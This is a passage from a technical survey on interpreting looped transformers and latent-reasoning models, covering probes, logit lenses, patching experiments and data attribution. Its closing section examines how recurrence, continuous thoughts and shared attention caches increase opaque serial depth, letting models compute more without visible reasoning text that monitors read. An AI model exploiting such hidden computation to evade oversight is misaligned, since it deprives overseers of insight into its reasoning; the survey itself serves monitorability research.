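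It is still unclear whether looped models need a separate dictionary for each loop, but the Jacobian lenses provide some evidence. Wang and Reid compared lenses fitted independently for different loops. In Huginn, lenses for the same position within a loop were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991. In Ouro, the average was 0.885 for matching positions and 0.716 for different positions. Similar lenses mean that a change to the state has similar effects in both loops, so a shared dictionary looks more promising for Huginn than for Ouro. However, loops with similar lenses may still contain different features, which also matters for training a dictionary.

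Wang and Reid did use one kind of dictionary, made from the lens's direction for each word instead of learned from the states. On another question about the boot-shaped country's old currency, "Italy" became more common across Ouro's loops while the wrong answer "euro" eventually declined. But 50 such directions explained on average only 21.5% of the variance in Ouro's states, 10.2% in Huginn's and 4.3% in Qwen's. Most of what the states contain lies outside this vocabulary, which leaves much for a learned dictionary to find.

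Differences in the size of the states could also distort the training of a shared dictionary. If states in the last loop are 100 times longer than in the first, their squared errors can be 10,000 times larger, and the early loops will have little effect on training. Rescaling the states would fix this. Subtracting each loop's average state might help too, because Olszowiec and colleagues found that the shifts in Ouro's attention heads between loops were nearly the same on every prompt. A researcher could then train the dictionary on some loops, measure its error on the others, and check whether adding the same entry has the same effect in each loop.

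## Does each loop carry out one step of an algorithm?

When a lens returns "Italy" from Ouro's second loop, nobody knows whether the model needed that concept to reach its answer, because ordinary text doesn't come with known intermediate steps. Researchers therefore train small looped models on artificial tasks where the correct result of every step is known, and check which step the model has reached after each loop.

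### Following a chain of links

The models in *Inside the Loop* follow a cycle through 16 numbered nodes. The prompt lists the cycle's links in random order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops. The training loss used only the output after the last loop, so it did not directly train the model to represent the nodes along the way.

The main model has four layers and loops them eight times. After every layer, the researchers trained linear probes to identify each node on the route, using the state just before the answer. They counted a node as readable once its probe's accuracy was at least 0.5 higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

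Suppose the prompt contains the links 6→2, 3→11, 2→9 and 11→6, among others, and asks for the node four hops from 3. The table shows each hop worked out by hand, alongside the point at which that hop became readable in one trained model, measured over many prompts.

| Hop | By hand | Node first readable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 → 11 | Loop 2, layer 4 |
| 2 | 11 → 6 | Loop 3, layer 3 |
| 3 | 6 → 2 | Loop 4, layer 3 |
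| 4 | 2 → 9 | Loop 4, layer 4 |

The nodes appear in the right order, but the first node takes two loops and the last two share one. The model also seems to take the longer route around the cycle. On a cycle of 16 nodes, twelve hops forward lead to the same node as four hops back, but probes on a version with 16 loops found all twelve forward nodes and little trace of the backward route.

A model can solve the task without this gradual pattern. An ordinary 32-layer transformer also learned the task in four of five runs at a lower learning rate. In one of those runs, none of the four nodes after the start was readable before layer 26, but all were readable by layer 30.

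To test whether the looped model uses the information the probes decode, the researchers replaced its states with those from a second prompt that had the same links but a different starting node, then ran the remaining loops. On six-hop questions, copying the states after loop 2 produced the second prompt's answer every time in two of three runs. In the third run, the states had to be copied after loop 6 to get the same result. The copied states determine the answer, but they might do so by carrying the starting node or the final answer.

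A stricter test copies the state from one prompt into another with different links. If the copied state has reached node 6 with two hops remaining, and the new prompt contains 6→14→1, a model that follows one link at a time should answer 1. Only one of five runs gave such answers more often than chance, and it did so in at most 19% of cases (chance is about 6%). The intermediate nodes are readable, but there is only weak evidence that later loops use the stored node to follow the next link.

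### How many steps fit in a loop?

The number of hops per loop depends on how many loops the model has. *Inside the Loop* compared three models with 32 virtual layers each on eight-hop questions:

| Model | Progress along the route |
|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 loops | About one hop per loop in two of three runs, finished by loop 12 |
| 4 layers, 8 loops | About one hop per loop, with a slow first hop and a later loop that makes two |
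| 8 layers, 4 loops | Several hops in a single loop |

The number of steps per loop can vary within one model. Wu and colleagues trained a two-layer block to follow eight links in eight loops. It advanced mainly one node per loop on one route and mainly two on another.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, measured the rate more systematically. Their models read a list of permutations, such as ways to rearrange four cards, and output the combined effect of all the permutations so far at every position. A model could work through the list in order, or combine neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, which would cover 32 positions in five rounds. The trained models worked in order. The solved part of the list grew by a roughly constant number of positions per loop, and training set that number:

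| Loops in training for a list of n permutations | Positions solved per loop |
|---|---|
| 2n | 0.51 |
| n | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4.00 |

So these models learned to go just fast enough to finish, within limits. Models that only had to track whether a string contained an odd number of 1s never went slower than about one position per loop, however many loops they had, and some harder tasks capped how fast the models could go.

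If a model solves positions at a constant rate per loop, we can predict which positions it will get wrong when it runs too few loops. Some models trained with about 8 loops for 32 positions got 69% of positions right with 8 loops and 97% with 16, but accuracy fell to 78% with 48 loops.

Tests that skip a loop or compare neighbouring loops miss this process once the state has settled. Zhang and colleagues instead recorded the first loop at which the output at each position reached its final value and stayed there. If a model solves two positions per loop, the output at position 20 should become final at about loop 10. Patching supported this measure, since corrupting the state at one position damaged only later positions that the model had not yet solved, and the boundary between solved and unsolved positions moved at the measured rate.

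### Does sharing weights produce the procedure?

Zhang and colleagues argue that weight sharing makes training more likely to produce this serial procedure. They built models with 12 virtual layers and varied how many distinct sets of weights those layers used, keeping the total number of parameters constant. On lists twice the training length, models with fully shared weights reached 21% accuracy, compared with 15% for models with fully separate weights. On a harder task with 60 possible permutations, models with three or more sets of weights failed to learn.

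The shared model lost its advantage when both models' layers had the same width, which gave the unshared model about ten times as many parameters. The unshared model then scored 26% on the first task and 15% on the second, compared with 21% and 10% for the shared model. Weight sharing therefore helps when models have the same number of parameters, but these results do not show that it is necessary.

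It is not sufficient either. Only 8 of 22 looped models trained from scratch on the 60-permutation task learned to chain permutations. None did with all 120 permutations of five objects under the usual training schedule. When the researchers first trained models to combine just two permutations, all ten runs succeeded, so the difficulty was in learning the single step and the chain at the same time.

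A learned procedure was easy to speed up. Zhang and colleagues retrained models that solved one position per loop, giving them fewer loops. All four runs on the 60-permutation task succeeded, and the models solved two positions per loop. Forcing the order by revealing one new permutation per loop did not work on these tasks.

### Combining facts stored in the weights

The prompts in *Inside the Loop* contain every link the model needs, but a language model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" must retrieve two facts from its weights, first that John Lennon performed the song and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. In an ordinary transformer, the second lookup happens in later layers, so those layers must store the second fact. A looped model can use the same layers for both lookups.

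*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40,000 invented facts. The models saw 5% of the facts only individually, never in two-fact training questions. Ordinary four-layer and eight-layer models never learned to combine these facts, but the same four-layer design with two or more loops did. In the eight-layer model, the logit lens could find the entity linking the two facts only from about layer 7, too late to look up the second fact.

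The looped model learned this procedure only after memorising the training questions. During memorisation, the lens showed answers without reliably showing the linking entity, so an analysis of an early checkpoint would have described a different mechanism. The model then learned to answer questions that combined familiar facts in new ways and, much later, after around 10,000 passes through the data, questions that combined the held-out facts. The failures of the plain looped model in *DiscoLoop* suggest that looping alone may not be enough.

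Kohli and colleagues also trained models on longer chains. A model with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 facts, an average of two facts per loop. Running it for more loops extended this to 24 facts. But beyond some number of loops, the correct answer's lead over the next-best answer shrank again.

### Why long chains break down

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) compares two small looped models that follow chains of relations between entities. One is a re-read loop whose number of loops matches the length of the input. The other is a carry loop based on Kohli and colleagues' design. Both were trained on chains of up to 11 hops.

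The re-read model comes closest to carrying out one step per loop. Its answer position holds the current entity, and attention from that position moves one relation along the input per loop. When Liang and colleagues replaced this entity with one from another prompt, the model applied the next relation in the original prompt to the new entity. Similar tests mostly failed in *Inside the Loop*. The carry model instead stores the entity reached at each hop at that relation's position, and advances one or two positions per loop.

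In the carry model, the logit lens can identify an entity even after the model has stopped being able to use it. Liang and colleagues copied one entity's state to a later position, either soon after the model had computed it or several loops later. The logit lens identified the entity from the older state 96.9% of the time, but the score for a correct next hop fell from 0.650 with the newer state to 0.038 with the older one. Adding a single direction to the older state raised its score to 0.698, and subtracting that direction from the newer state lowered its score to 0.031.

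In the re-read model, each relation has a similar marker that indicates whether the model has already used it. Replacing a relation's state with its own state from two loops later made the model skip that relation. At hop 14, beyond the training range, this cut accuracy from 93.8% to 9.4%. Adding the marker's direction restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length had no effect. A probe that decodes only the relation's identity would miss whether the relation had been used.

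Long inputs degrade both the stored entity and the marker for unused relations. On inputs of length 30, the re-read model made 5.5% of hops 12 to 19 correctly. When the researchers replaced the state at the answer position with the state from the same loop of a length-20 run, accuracy on those hops rose to 83.6%. The relations were therefore still mostly usable, and the damage was largely in the stored entity. The marker for unused relations also weakened later in the chain, falling to about a third of its usual strength by hop 23.

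Neither model reliably repairs its mistakes. If each hop fails with probability h and errors are permanent, the chance of getting all K hops right is (1 − h)ᴷ. At h = 0.02, this is 80% for 11 hops and 55% for 30. These measurements suggest that h grows with distance, in which case accuracy falls even faster.

### Correct answers without the steps

Liang and colleagues also found models that generalised to longer inputs although their early intermediate values were hard to read. One task repeatedly multiplies a number s by an input x, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by M. Suppose M = 10 and the last x is 5. Every even s then gives 1 and every odd s gives 6, so the model needs only the parity of s to compute the result. If M is prime, different values of s give different results unless x is a multiple of M.

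Both models generalised more often when M was not prime. With M = 50, the re-read model could reach correct answers even though most intermediate values became clear only near the end. A probe for the exact value may fail here because the model can compute the answer without that value.

Kohli and colleagues had to rule out a similar shortcut. In an early version of their experiment, models trained on chains of up to 40 hops appeared to solve chains of 80. Patching a 60-hop example showed that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. Different starting entities often led to the same entity, so the end of the chain nearly determined the answer. They then rebuilt the data so that no relation maps two entities to the same one, which forces the model to use the whole chain.

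### Do small puzzle solvers reason or guess?

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a 27-million-parameter network that repeatedly updates an internal state and then outputs a completed puzzle. It solves 55% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. Training computes gradients through only one pass at a time, which the designers justified by assuming that a correct solution is a fixed point.

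Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that the assumption holds on hard puzzles but often fails on easy ones. Given puzzles with just one row or one cell missing, HRM kept the correct solution only about 75% of the time, and sometimes it never found the single missing number. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed this and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles to 59.9%.

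On individual puzzles, HRM's error usually stays level for many passes and then drops suddenly to zero. The drops come at different times for different puzzles, so the average error falls smoothly from pass to pass, which looks like gradual reasoning.

During the level stretch, the state often stays near a fixed point that corresponds to a wrong solution. Ren and Liu mapped one such case by starting the model from many states. States near the correct fixed point reached the solution in one or two passes, while those near the wrong one got stuck for many passes or permanently. The wrong solution broke few Sudoku rules, and moving from it towards the correct solution broke more at first.

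Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses a fixed point instead of reasoning towards one. They gave it more guesses by relabelling the digits, which produces an equivalent puzzle, and by combining votes from ten training checkpoints. These changes, together with the extra training data, raised accuracy to 96.9%.

The evidence for competing fixed points is good, but the evidence for "guessing" is weaker. A step-by-step solver that sometimes makes mistakes would also benefit from voting over several attempts. An error that stays flat doesn't rule out hidden progress either. In most of the probed runs in *Inside the Loop*, the model's output layer gave only the final answer, even where probes could read the intermediate nodes.

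Results from the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) suggest that part of HRM's weakness came from its training. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) reports that TRM, with 5 million parameters, solves 87.4% of the same puzzles when gradients pass through a full cycle of updates, but 56.5% with HRM's one-pass gradient. TRM still has similar traps around wrong solutions on several types of puzzle, according to *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), which also shows that random noise in the state helps the model escape them.

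TRM's decoded grid also shows only part of its computation. *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) reports that one of TRM's two states decodes to the solved grid, while the other looks unrelated to the solution. But using a single state lowers accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme by 15.5 percentage points, as *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) notes, so watching only the grid is not enough to determine how TRM finds its answers.

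### Which training examples affect which loop?

Data attribution asks which training examples shaped a model's answer. A standard method, TracIn, compares gradients at checkpoints saved during training:

influence(z, z′) = Σ_k η_k g_k(z) · g_k(z′)

Here g_k(z) is the gradient of the loss on training example z at checkpoint k, g_k(z′) is the gradient for test example z′, and η_k is the learning rate. A positive score means that training on z tended to reduce the loss on z′.

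In a looped model, the gradient for the shared weights is a sum of one term per loop, g(z′) = φ_1 + … + φ_T. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, use this to split the score:

influence at loop t = Σ_k η_k g_k(z) · φ_{k,t}(z′)

The scores for all loops add up exactly to TracIn's total for the shared weights. Suppose we use one checkpoint with a learning rate of 1, and the training example's gradient is (1, 2). If the test example's gradient is (2, 1) from loop 1 and (0, −2) from loop 2, the two influences are 4 and −4. TracIn gives a total of 0, which makes the training example look irrelevant, although it helps through the first loop and hurts through the second. Kaissis and colleagues list detecting such cancellation as one use of their method, but their main experiments concern when influence occurs.

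In one experiment, a looped model had to decide whether a string contained an odd number of 1s. On the alternating input 0101…, influence rose and fell every four loops, and the hidden state cycled through four clusters. A procedure that reads one bit per loop would also repeat every four loops, because the running count goes even, odd, odd, even, which gives four combinations of current bit and count. Kaissis and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with a table that assigned an answer to each cluster. With this table, the model was 100% accurate on alternating inputs and about 93% accurate on ordinary inputs of length 40.

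Other results are harder to interpret. On Sudoku, harder training puzzles had more of their influence in the second half of the loops, but only by about one percentage point. In a 328-million-parameter chat model, the last loop usually accounted for at least half of the influence on maths problems, whether the model ran a few loops or 16. The researchers suggest that the model tracks how many loops remain, but a simpler explanation is that its state settles. If each loop halves the effect of an earlier change, gradients also halve with every loop further back, so the last loop gets about half of the total even if the model doesn't track the remaining loops.

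The scores also measure only how gradients line up during training. To test whether an example caused a behaviour in a particular loop, researchers would have to retrain the model without that example and examine the loop again.

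## What do the continuous thoughts of latent-reasoning models contain?

Latent-reasoning models such as Coconut and CODI place their continuous thoughts at extra positions between the question and the answer. Unlike a looped transformer, they run each layer only once per position. Later positions can attend to both the question and the thoughts, so the model can answer from the question without using the thoughts.

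### Training a model to skip the written steps

Coconut comes from Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They started with GPT-2 and a set of problems with written solutions, then replaced the written steps in stages. With two thoughts per step, training on a three-step maths problem goes like this:

| Stage | What follows the question |
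|---|---|
| 0 | Step 1, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 1 | 2 thoughts, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, step 3, answer |
| 3 | 6 thoughts, answer |

The loss covers only the remaining text, so a thought doesn't have to encode the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict what comes later.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, dropped the stages. One model learns two tasks together: as a "teacher" it writes out its reasoning, and as a "student" it produces six thoughts and then the answer. An extra loss pulls the student's state towards the teacher's at the token just before the answer:

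L = (1/M) Σ_ℓ |h_ℓ(teacher) − h_ℓ(student)|

Here M is the number of layers. Without this loss, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. The teacher's text leaves out the last step of the solution because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it.

### What each account predicts

Hao and colleagues concluded that a Coconut thought can hold several candidate paths at once. Shen and colleagues found intermediate results in CODI's thoughts. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the thoughts are placeholders and that the model relies on shortcuts. The extra positions may also let the model do more computation, whatever vector it feeds into them.

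| Account | Decoding a thought | Swapping thoughts between problems | Deleting all thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stored result | One value stands out | Answer changes to fit the new value | Accuracy falls |
| Several paths | Several candidates, fewer later on | Model continues from the other candidates | Accuracy falls if the task needs search |
| Room to compute | Nothing, or by-products | Little change | Accuracy falls |
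| Shortcut | Nothing, or by-products | Little change | Little change |

More than one of these can be true, since a model may use its thoughts on one task and not on another.

### Is Coconut searching?

The evidence that a continuous thought can hold several reasoning paths comes from ProsQA, a logic task that Hao and colleagues designed. The prompt lists facts such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model must find a chain of facts that links an entity to a category. To see what a thought contained, the researchers stopped the latent reasoning early and measured the probability of each concept the model might write next. In one problem about "Alex", the leading candidate after one thought was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts it was "rorpus", a concept on a different branch, with a probability of 0.87. Hao and colleagues compare this process to breadth-first search,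 which examines all the options at one depth before going deeper. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, still presents this kind of search as a demonstrated ability.

But a model that is merely unsure about its next word also spreads its probability over several candidates. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for the same pattern in a control model, which went through Coconut's staged training but received fixed, learned "pause" vectors instead of its own hidden states. The pattern appeared there too. The accuracy figures that Hao and colleagues published also point to the training:

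| GPT-2 version | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Trained on answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Staged training with pause vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Staged training, no thoughts at all | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Thoughts without staged training | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Nearly all of Coconut's gain on ProsQA comes from the staged training, but on GSM8K the fed-back vectors add ten percentage points over the pause vectors.

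When Aswal and colleagues deleted the thoughts from their own Coconut model, its ProsQA accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8%. The thoughts also hardly changed from one position to the next, which is hard to reconcile with a search that goes one level deeper with each thought. They did change in the few directions that most affected the loss, and amplifying those directions by large factors flipped more answers than amplifying random ones. Aswal and colleagues conclude that a thought's influence is a matter of degree. Such large edits show that the thoughts can affect the answer, but not that they normally do.

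Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, controlled for training in another way. They trained each model to answer directly, with written reasoning and with continuous thoughts, using the same data for all three modes. On ProsQA and a similar logic task, Coconut's thoughts gave no advantage over answering directly, and CODI's accuracy with thoughts was within 0.4 percentage points of its accuracy without them. Hao and colleagues cite theoretical work in which continuous thoughts hold several paths at once, so this is possible in principle. The model might also search while it reads the prompt, but there is little sign that it needs its thoughts to search on ProsQA.

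### Arithmetic is different

In tests by Aswal and colleagues, deleting the thoughts cut accuracy on GSM8K from 35.7% to 7.7% for Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% for CODI. The thoughts contribute less than these drops suggest. Coconut's 7.7% is well below the 16.5% of a GPT-2 trained only on answers, so part of the drop probably occurs because Coconut's final training stage never included problems without thoughts. One Coconut variant, trained with its stages partly mixed together, improved from 30.8% to 39.1% without thoughts, possibly because it went back to writing out its steps.

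In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, an Alignment Forum post, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues used a fairer baseline. They trained a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B to answer either directly or after continuous thoughts, with the same weights. The thoughts raised its accuracy from 36.7% to 41.6% on GSM8K and from 67.8% to 83.3% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, but did not help on common-sense questions. Shen and colleagues had reported a larger gap on GSM8K, 55.6% against 30.9%, but their baseline was a separate model trained without written reasoning.

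### One problem, thought by thought

Cywinski and colleagues then examined what the thoughts contained. One of their prompts describes a team that starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each current member recruits 2 more people. The solution takes three steps: 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, and 8 + 16 = 24.

The table shows the logit lens output for this problem. The last column comes from a larger test with ten sets of numbers in 20 problem templates. In that test, the researchers replaced one thought with an average of thoughts from problems with different intermediate results.

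| Thought | Decoded | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Nothing clear | None |
| 3 | 8 | Accuracy falls |
| 4 | Nothing clear | None |
| 5 | 16 | Accuracy falls |
| 6 | Nothing clear | None |

The answer, 24, does not appear in any thought. This fits CODI's training, since the teacher's text omits the last step. Replacing the third or fifth thought with an average from other problems with the same intermediate results did no harm. The model therefore needs the right number at these positions, but the rest of the vector seems to matter little.

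A fall in accuracy could still mean that the replacement disrupted the model in general, so a more informative test is to predict a particular wrong answer. If the researcher replaces the fifth thought with an average from problems whose second result was 20, a model that uses the stored number should now answer 8 + 20 = 28. Cywinski and colleagues found that these predicted answers almost never appeared in normal runs and were much more common after the replacement than after inserting a random vector. They still weren't very frequent, perhaps because the prompt still pointed to the original answer.

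To remove that influence, the researchers averaged the prompt's activations over 50 versions of the problem with different numbers, which kept its structure but blurred the numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Putting back the original thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well, while thoughts with different results did not help. This is good evidence that the thoughts store intermediate results, although they were enough on their own to solve only a minority of the problems.

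### Why a readable number may be unused

Studies that only decode thoughts report higher success rates. When CODI answered correctly, Shen and colleagues found the reference intermediate results among the top five decoded tokens 97.1% of the time for one-step problems, 83.9% for two-step problems and 75.0% for three-step problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for whole solutions, requiring each step's inputs to appear before its result. They found a whole solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, compared with at most 8% when they searched for solutions taken from other problems. For three of their four models, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% when numbers in the question didn't count as available inputs.

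None of this shows that the model used the numbers. Cywinski and colleagues noticed that their model could partly work out the intermediate results, and even the answer, while reading the prompt, so a thought might contain a copy that nothing later depends on. The numbers could also come from training on written solutions, because a model that has learned to write "8" after a certain question may have "8" in its final-layer state at that point anyway.

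Aswal and colleagues ran controls that make this a real concern. Their model with fixed pause vectors had more decodable intermediate results than CODI. *Scratchpad Thinking*, an earlier study of CODI, described a cycle in which even-numbered thoughts store numbers and odd-numbered ones compute with them. Aswal and colleagues found a similar alternation in a model trained only on written reasoning. Patching gave stronger evidence that the thoughts affect the output. In both Coconut and CODI, copying all the thoughts from one arithmetic problem into a run on another restored more of the first problem's output than copying any other set of positions.

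Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked decoded steps by editing the prompt. If a thought seems to hold 3 + 5 = 8, changing the 5 to a 6 should change the decoded number to 9. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, every step of a solution passed at least one of three such checks in 93% of correct answers, and all three in 67%. Passing these checks confirms where the number comes from, but the answer may still not depend on it. Testing that requires changing the number inside the thought, leaving the prompt alone, and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

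### The same number in six places

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, show how much the information that can be decoded from a model's continuous thoughts can differ from the information the model uses. They trained a three-layer CODI model on the multiply-and-add-1 task from the work on looped transformers, with results taken modulo 50. For the inputs 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate result is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22, and the answer is 22 × 4 + 1 = 89 modulo 50, or 39.

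The intermediate result was decodable at all six thoughts, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. Liang and Pan then changed the second input, which alters the intermediate result, and restored the original state one position at a time. In the best layer, restoring the marker that opens the latent reasoning always recovered the original answer. Restoring the first thought recovered it about 80% of the time and restoring the second about 70%, but restoring a later thought never did.

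This doesn't quite prove that the later thoughts are unused, because the answer position can still read the wrong number from the earlier ones. In a further experiment, Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to the thoughts and their opening and closing markers, which cut accuracy to 3.8%, and then let it attend to just one of these positions. Access to any one of the first four thoughts restored most of the accuracy. The third and fourth therefore hold usable copies, while the fifth and sixth hold a number that can be read with a lens but that the model apparently cannot use. Liang and colleagues found something similar in looped transformers, where an entity stayed readable after the model could no longer use it in further reasoning.

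The answer position reads the last input directly from the prompt rather than from the thoughts, so restoring the thoughts had no effect when the researchers had changed that input. The thoughts therefore contain only part of the calculation, even when it has just two steps.

With four or more steps, and even with 31, only the last one or two intermediate results remain decodable. Giving the model up to 20 thoughts did not make the others decodable. Liang and Pan attribute this to how much information the task lets the model discard. As in the looped models' version of the task, an input merges different numbers into one result when it shares a factor with the divisor, and 29 of the 49 possible inputs share one with 50. The chance that three inputs in a row all keep different numbers distinct is only (20/49)³, or about 7%. A model can therefore often do well with a rough summary of the early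 steps. When the divisor is prime, no input merges different numbers. Accuracy then drops sharply, and even the late intermediate results are no longer decodable.

### Swapping thoughts in larger models

The best evidence that continuous thoughts act as placeholders comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to use five Coconut thoughts. They then swapped either the thoughts or the written reasoning between unrelated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

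| Model | Written reasoning: accuracy before and after swap | Thoughts: accuracy before and after swap | Answers changed (written / thoughts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% / 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% / 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% / 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% / 23.1% |

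These models clearly did not need the right thoughts to answer MMLU questions. But they had learned to use thoughts on ProntoQA, a logic task that is quite different from MMLU. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that smaller models rarely needed any thoughts on ProntoQA. It would be more surprising if swapping thoughts had no effect on arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on data with built-in shortcuts. In one experiment, they added a passage about the correct answer to every training question. The model then scored almost 100% when a test passage favoured the correct answer, 13% without a passage, and almost zero when the passage favoured a wrong answer. Errors rose sharply from the second round of training, when thoughts first replaced written steps, and the researchers attribute the errors to the thoughts. However, they did not train a comparison model on the same data with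 written reasoning throughout, so the extra training on biased data could also be responsible.

### Where the readable steps come from

The models with the clearest stored results all learned from written solutions. Liang and Pan found that the late intermediate results remained decodable when they removed only CODI's distillation loss, but disappeared when they also removed the teacher's training on written steps. Cywinski and colleagues expect that models trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no written examples, may develop thoughts that the logit lens cannot decode.

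Even with written examples, the thoughts contain more than the decoded words. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out the kind of intermediate results they had decoded from CODI, and it reached only 34.0% on GSM8K, compared with CODI's 43.7%. The thoughts can also become less readable as models grow. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, moving Coconut from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 1B lowered the share of problems for which the thoughts contained a verified solution by up to 49 percentage points. For CODI, the share changed by at most 8 points.

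## How much does recurrence hide from people who monitor a model?

Developers who monitor a deployed model mostly read what it writes and seldom decode its hidden vectors. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which one AI model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it produced while planning them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

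Monitoring a model by reading its text works partly because an ordinary transformer can take only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write a token. If a problem needs more steps than that, some intermediate results have to appear in the text. Loops, recurrent states and continuous thoughts can all raise this limit.

### Counting the steps between words

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They represent the computation as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and mark the points where people can read the intermediate result. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between those points, so it counts only operations that have to wait for one another. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because the circuit can add several pairs at once,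 while applying a nonlinear function eight times in succession generally has a depth of eight.

The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer needs a multiplication and an activation function, for a depth of 2. The second needs a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function, for a depth of 4. The output needs a multiplication and two rounds of addition, for a depth of 3. The total depth is 9.

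By the same method, the upper bounds on depth for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 (1 billion parameters) to 11,662 (27 billion). The true depths may be lower, since a shallower circuit might compute the same function. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one operation, which lowers the bound for the smallest of these models to 1,954. Depths are therefore comparable only if they were calculated by the same method.

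For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the residual stream and S the length of the text in tokens, with both logarithms rounded up. At a width of 4,096 and a length of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 48 + 17 + 17 = 82. The table applies this figure to several designs. The last row uses a simpler count: each step of the recurrent layer has to add up 4,096 products, which takes at least 12 rounds.

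| Design | Steps in a row | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| 64 layers, run once | 64 layers | 5,200 |
| 32 layers, looped twice | 64 virtual layers | 5,200 |
| 32 layers, looped 8 times | 256 virtual layers | 21,000 |
| 64 layers, 100 continuous thoughts | 6,400 layers | 525,000 |
| One nonlinear recurrent layer, state carried over the whole text | 131,072 updates | over 1.5 million |

By this measure, looping 32 layers twice gives the same depth as stacking 64. In either design, lengthening the text from one token to 131,072 raises the depth by only about a quarter. The increase is small because, at each virtual layer, a token reads only what earlier tokens had computed by that same layer, so every path keeps moving up the stack and ends when it reaches the top.

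If all loops share one store of attention keys and values, an option that Geiping and colleagues proposed for saving memory, the first loop at one token can read what the last loop stored at the previous token. A chain of computation can therefore pass through all the layers again at every token, and Sheffield and colleagues point out that depth then grows in proportion to the length of the text. Two models with the same number of loops can differ enormously in depth if only one of them shares its store across loops.

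Mamba and DeltaNet layers also carry a state across the whole text, but they add much less depth than the last row suggests, because their updates are linear in the state. Applying h' = 0.5h + 1 and then h' = 0.5h + 2 has the same effect as the single update h' = 0.25h + 2.5. A circuit can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then keep merging the results in pairs, covering 131,072 tokens in 17 rounds. Each merge takes more computation in a DeltaNet layer, whose updates are matrices. Sheffield and colleagues calculate a noticeably higher depth per layer for Kimi-K3, which uses a DeltaNet variant, than for ordinary transformers. They find this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth built from stacked layers.

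Depth measures how much hidden reasoning a model could do, and a model may do less. The gap can be large. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 12,200 of the depth comes from a normalisation procedure that repeats many times in each of the 61 layers, yet each run handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure.

### Which states count as readable?

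The result also depends on where people can read the computation. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines a whole block of text over as many as 48 steps, is a clear case. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is only 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the drafts between steps count as readable, and roughly 48 times if they do not. (It usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which cuts the larger figure to about a third.)

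Looped models raise the same question, since lenses can turn the state after each loop into words. If those readings counted, the opaque depth of Ouro-2.6B would be one pass through its 48 layers instead of four passes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating a state as readable if people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning. Huginn would do badly on this test when working out sums, because lenses found the answer but little sign of the intermediate results.

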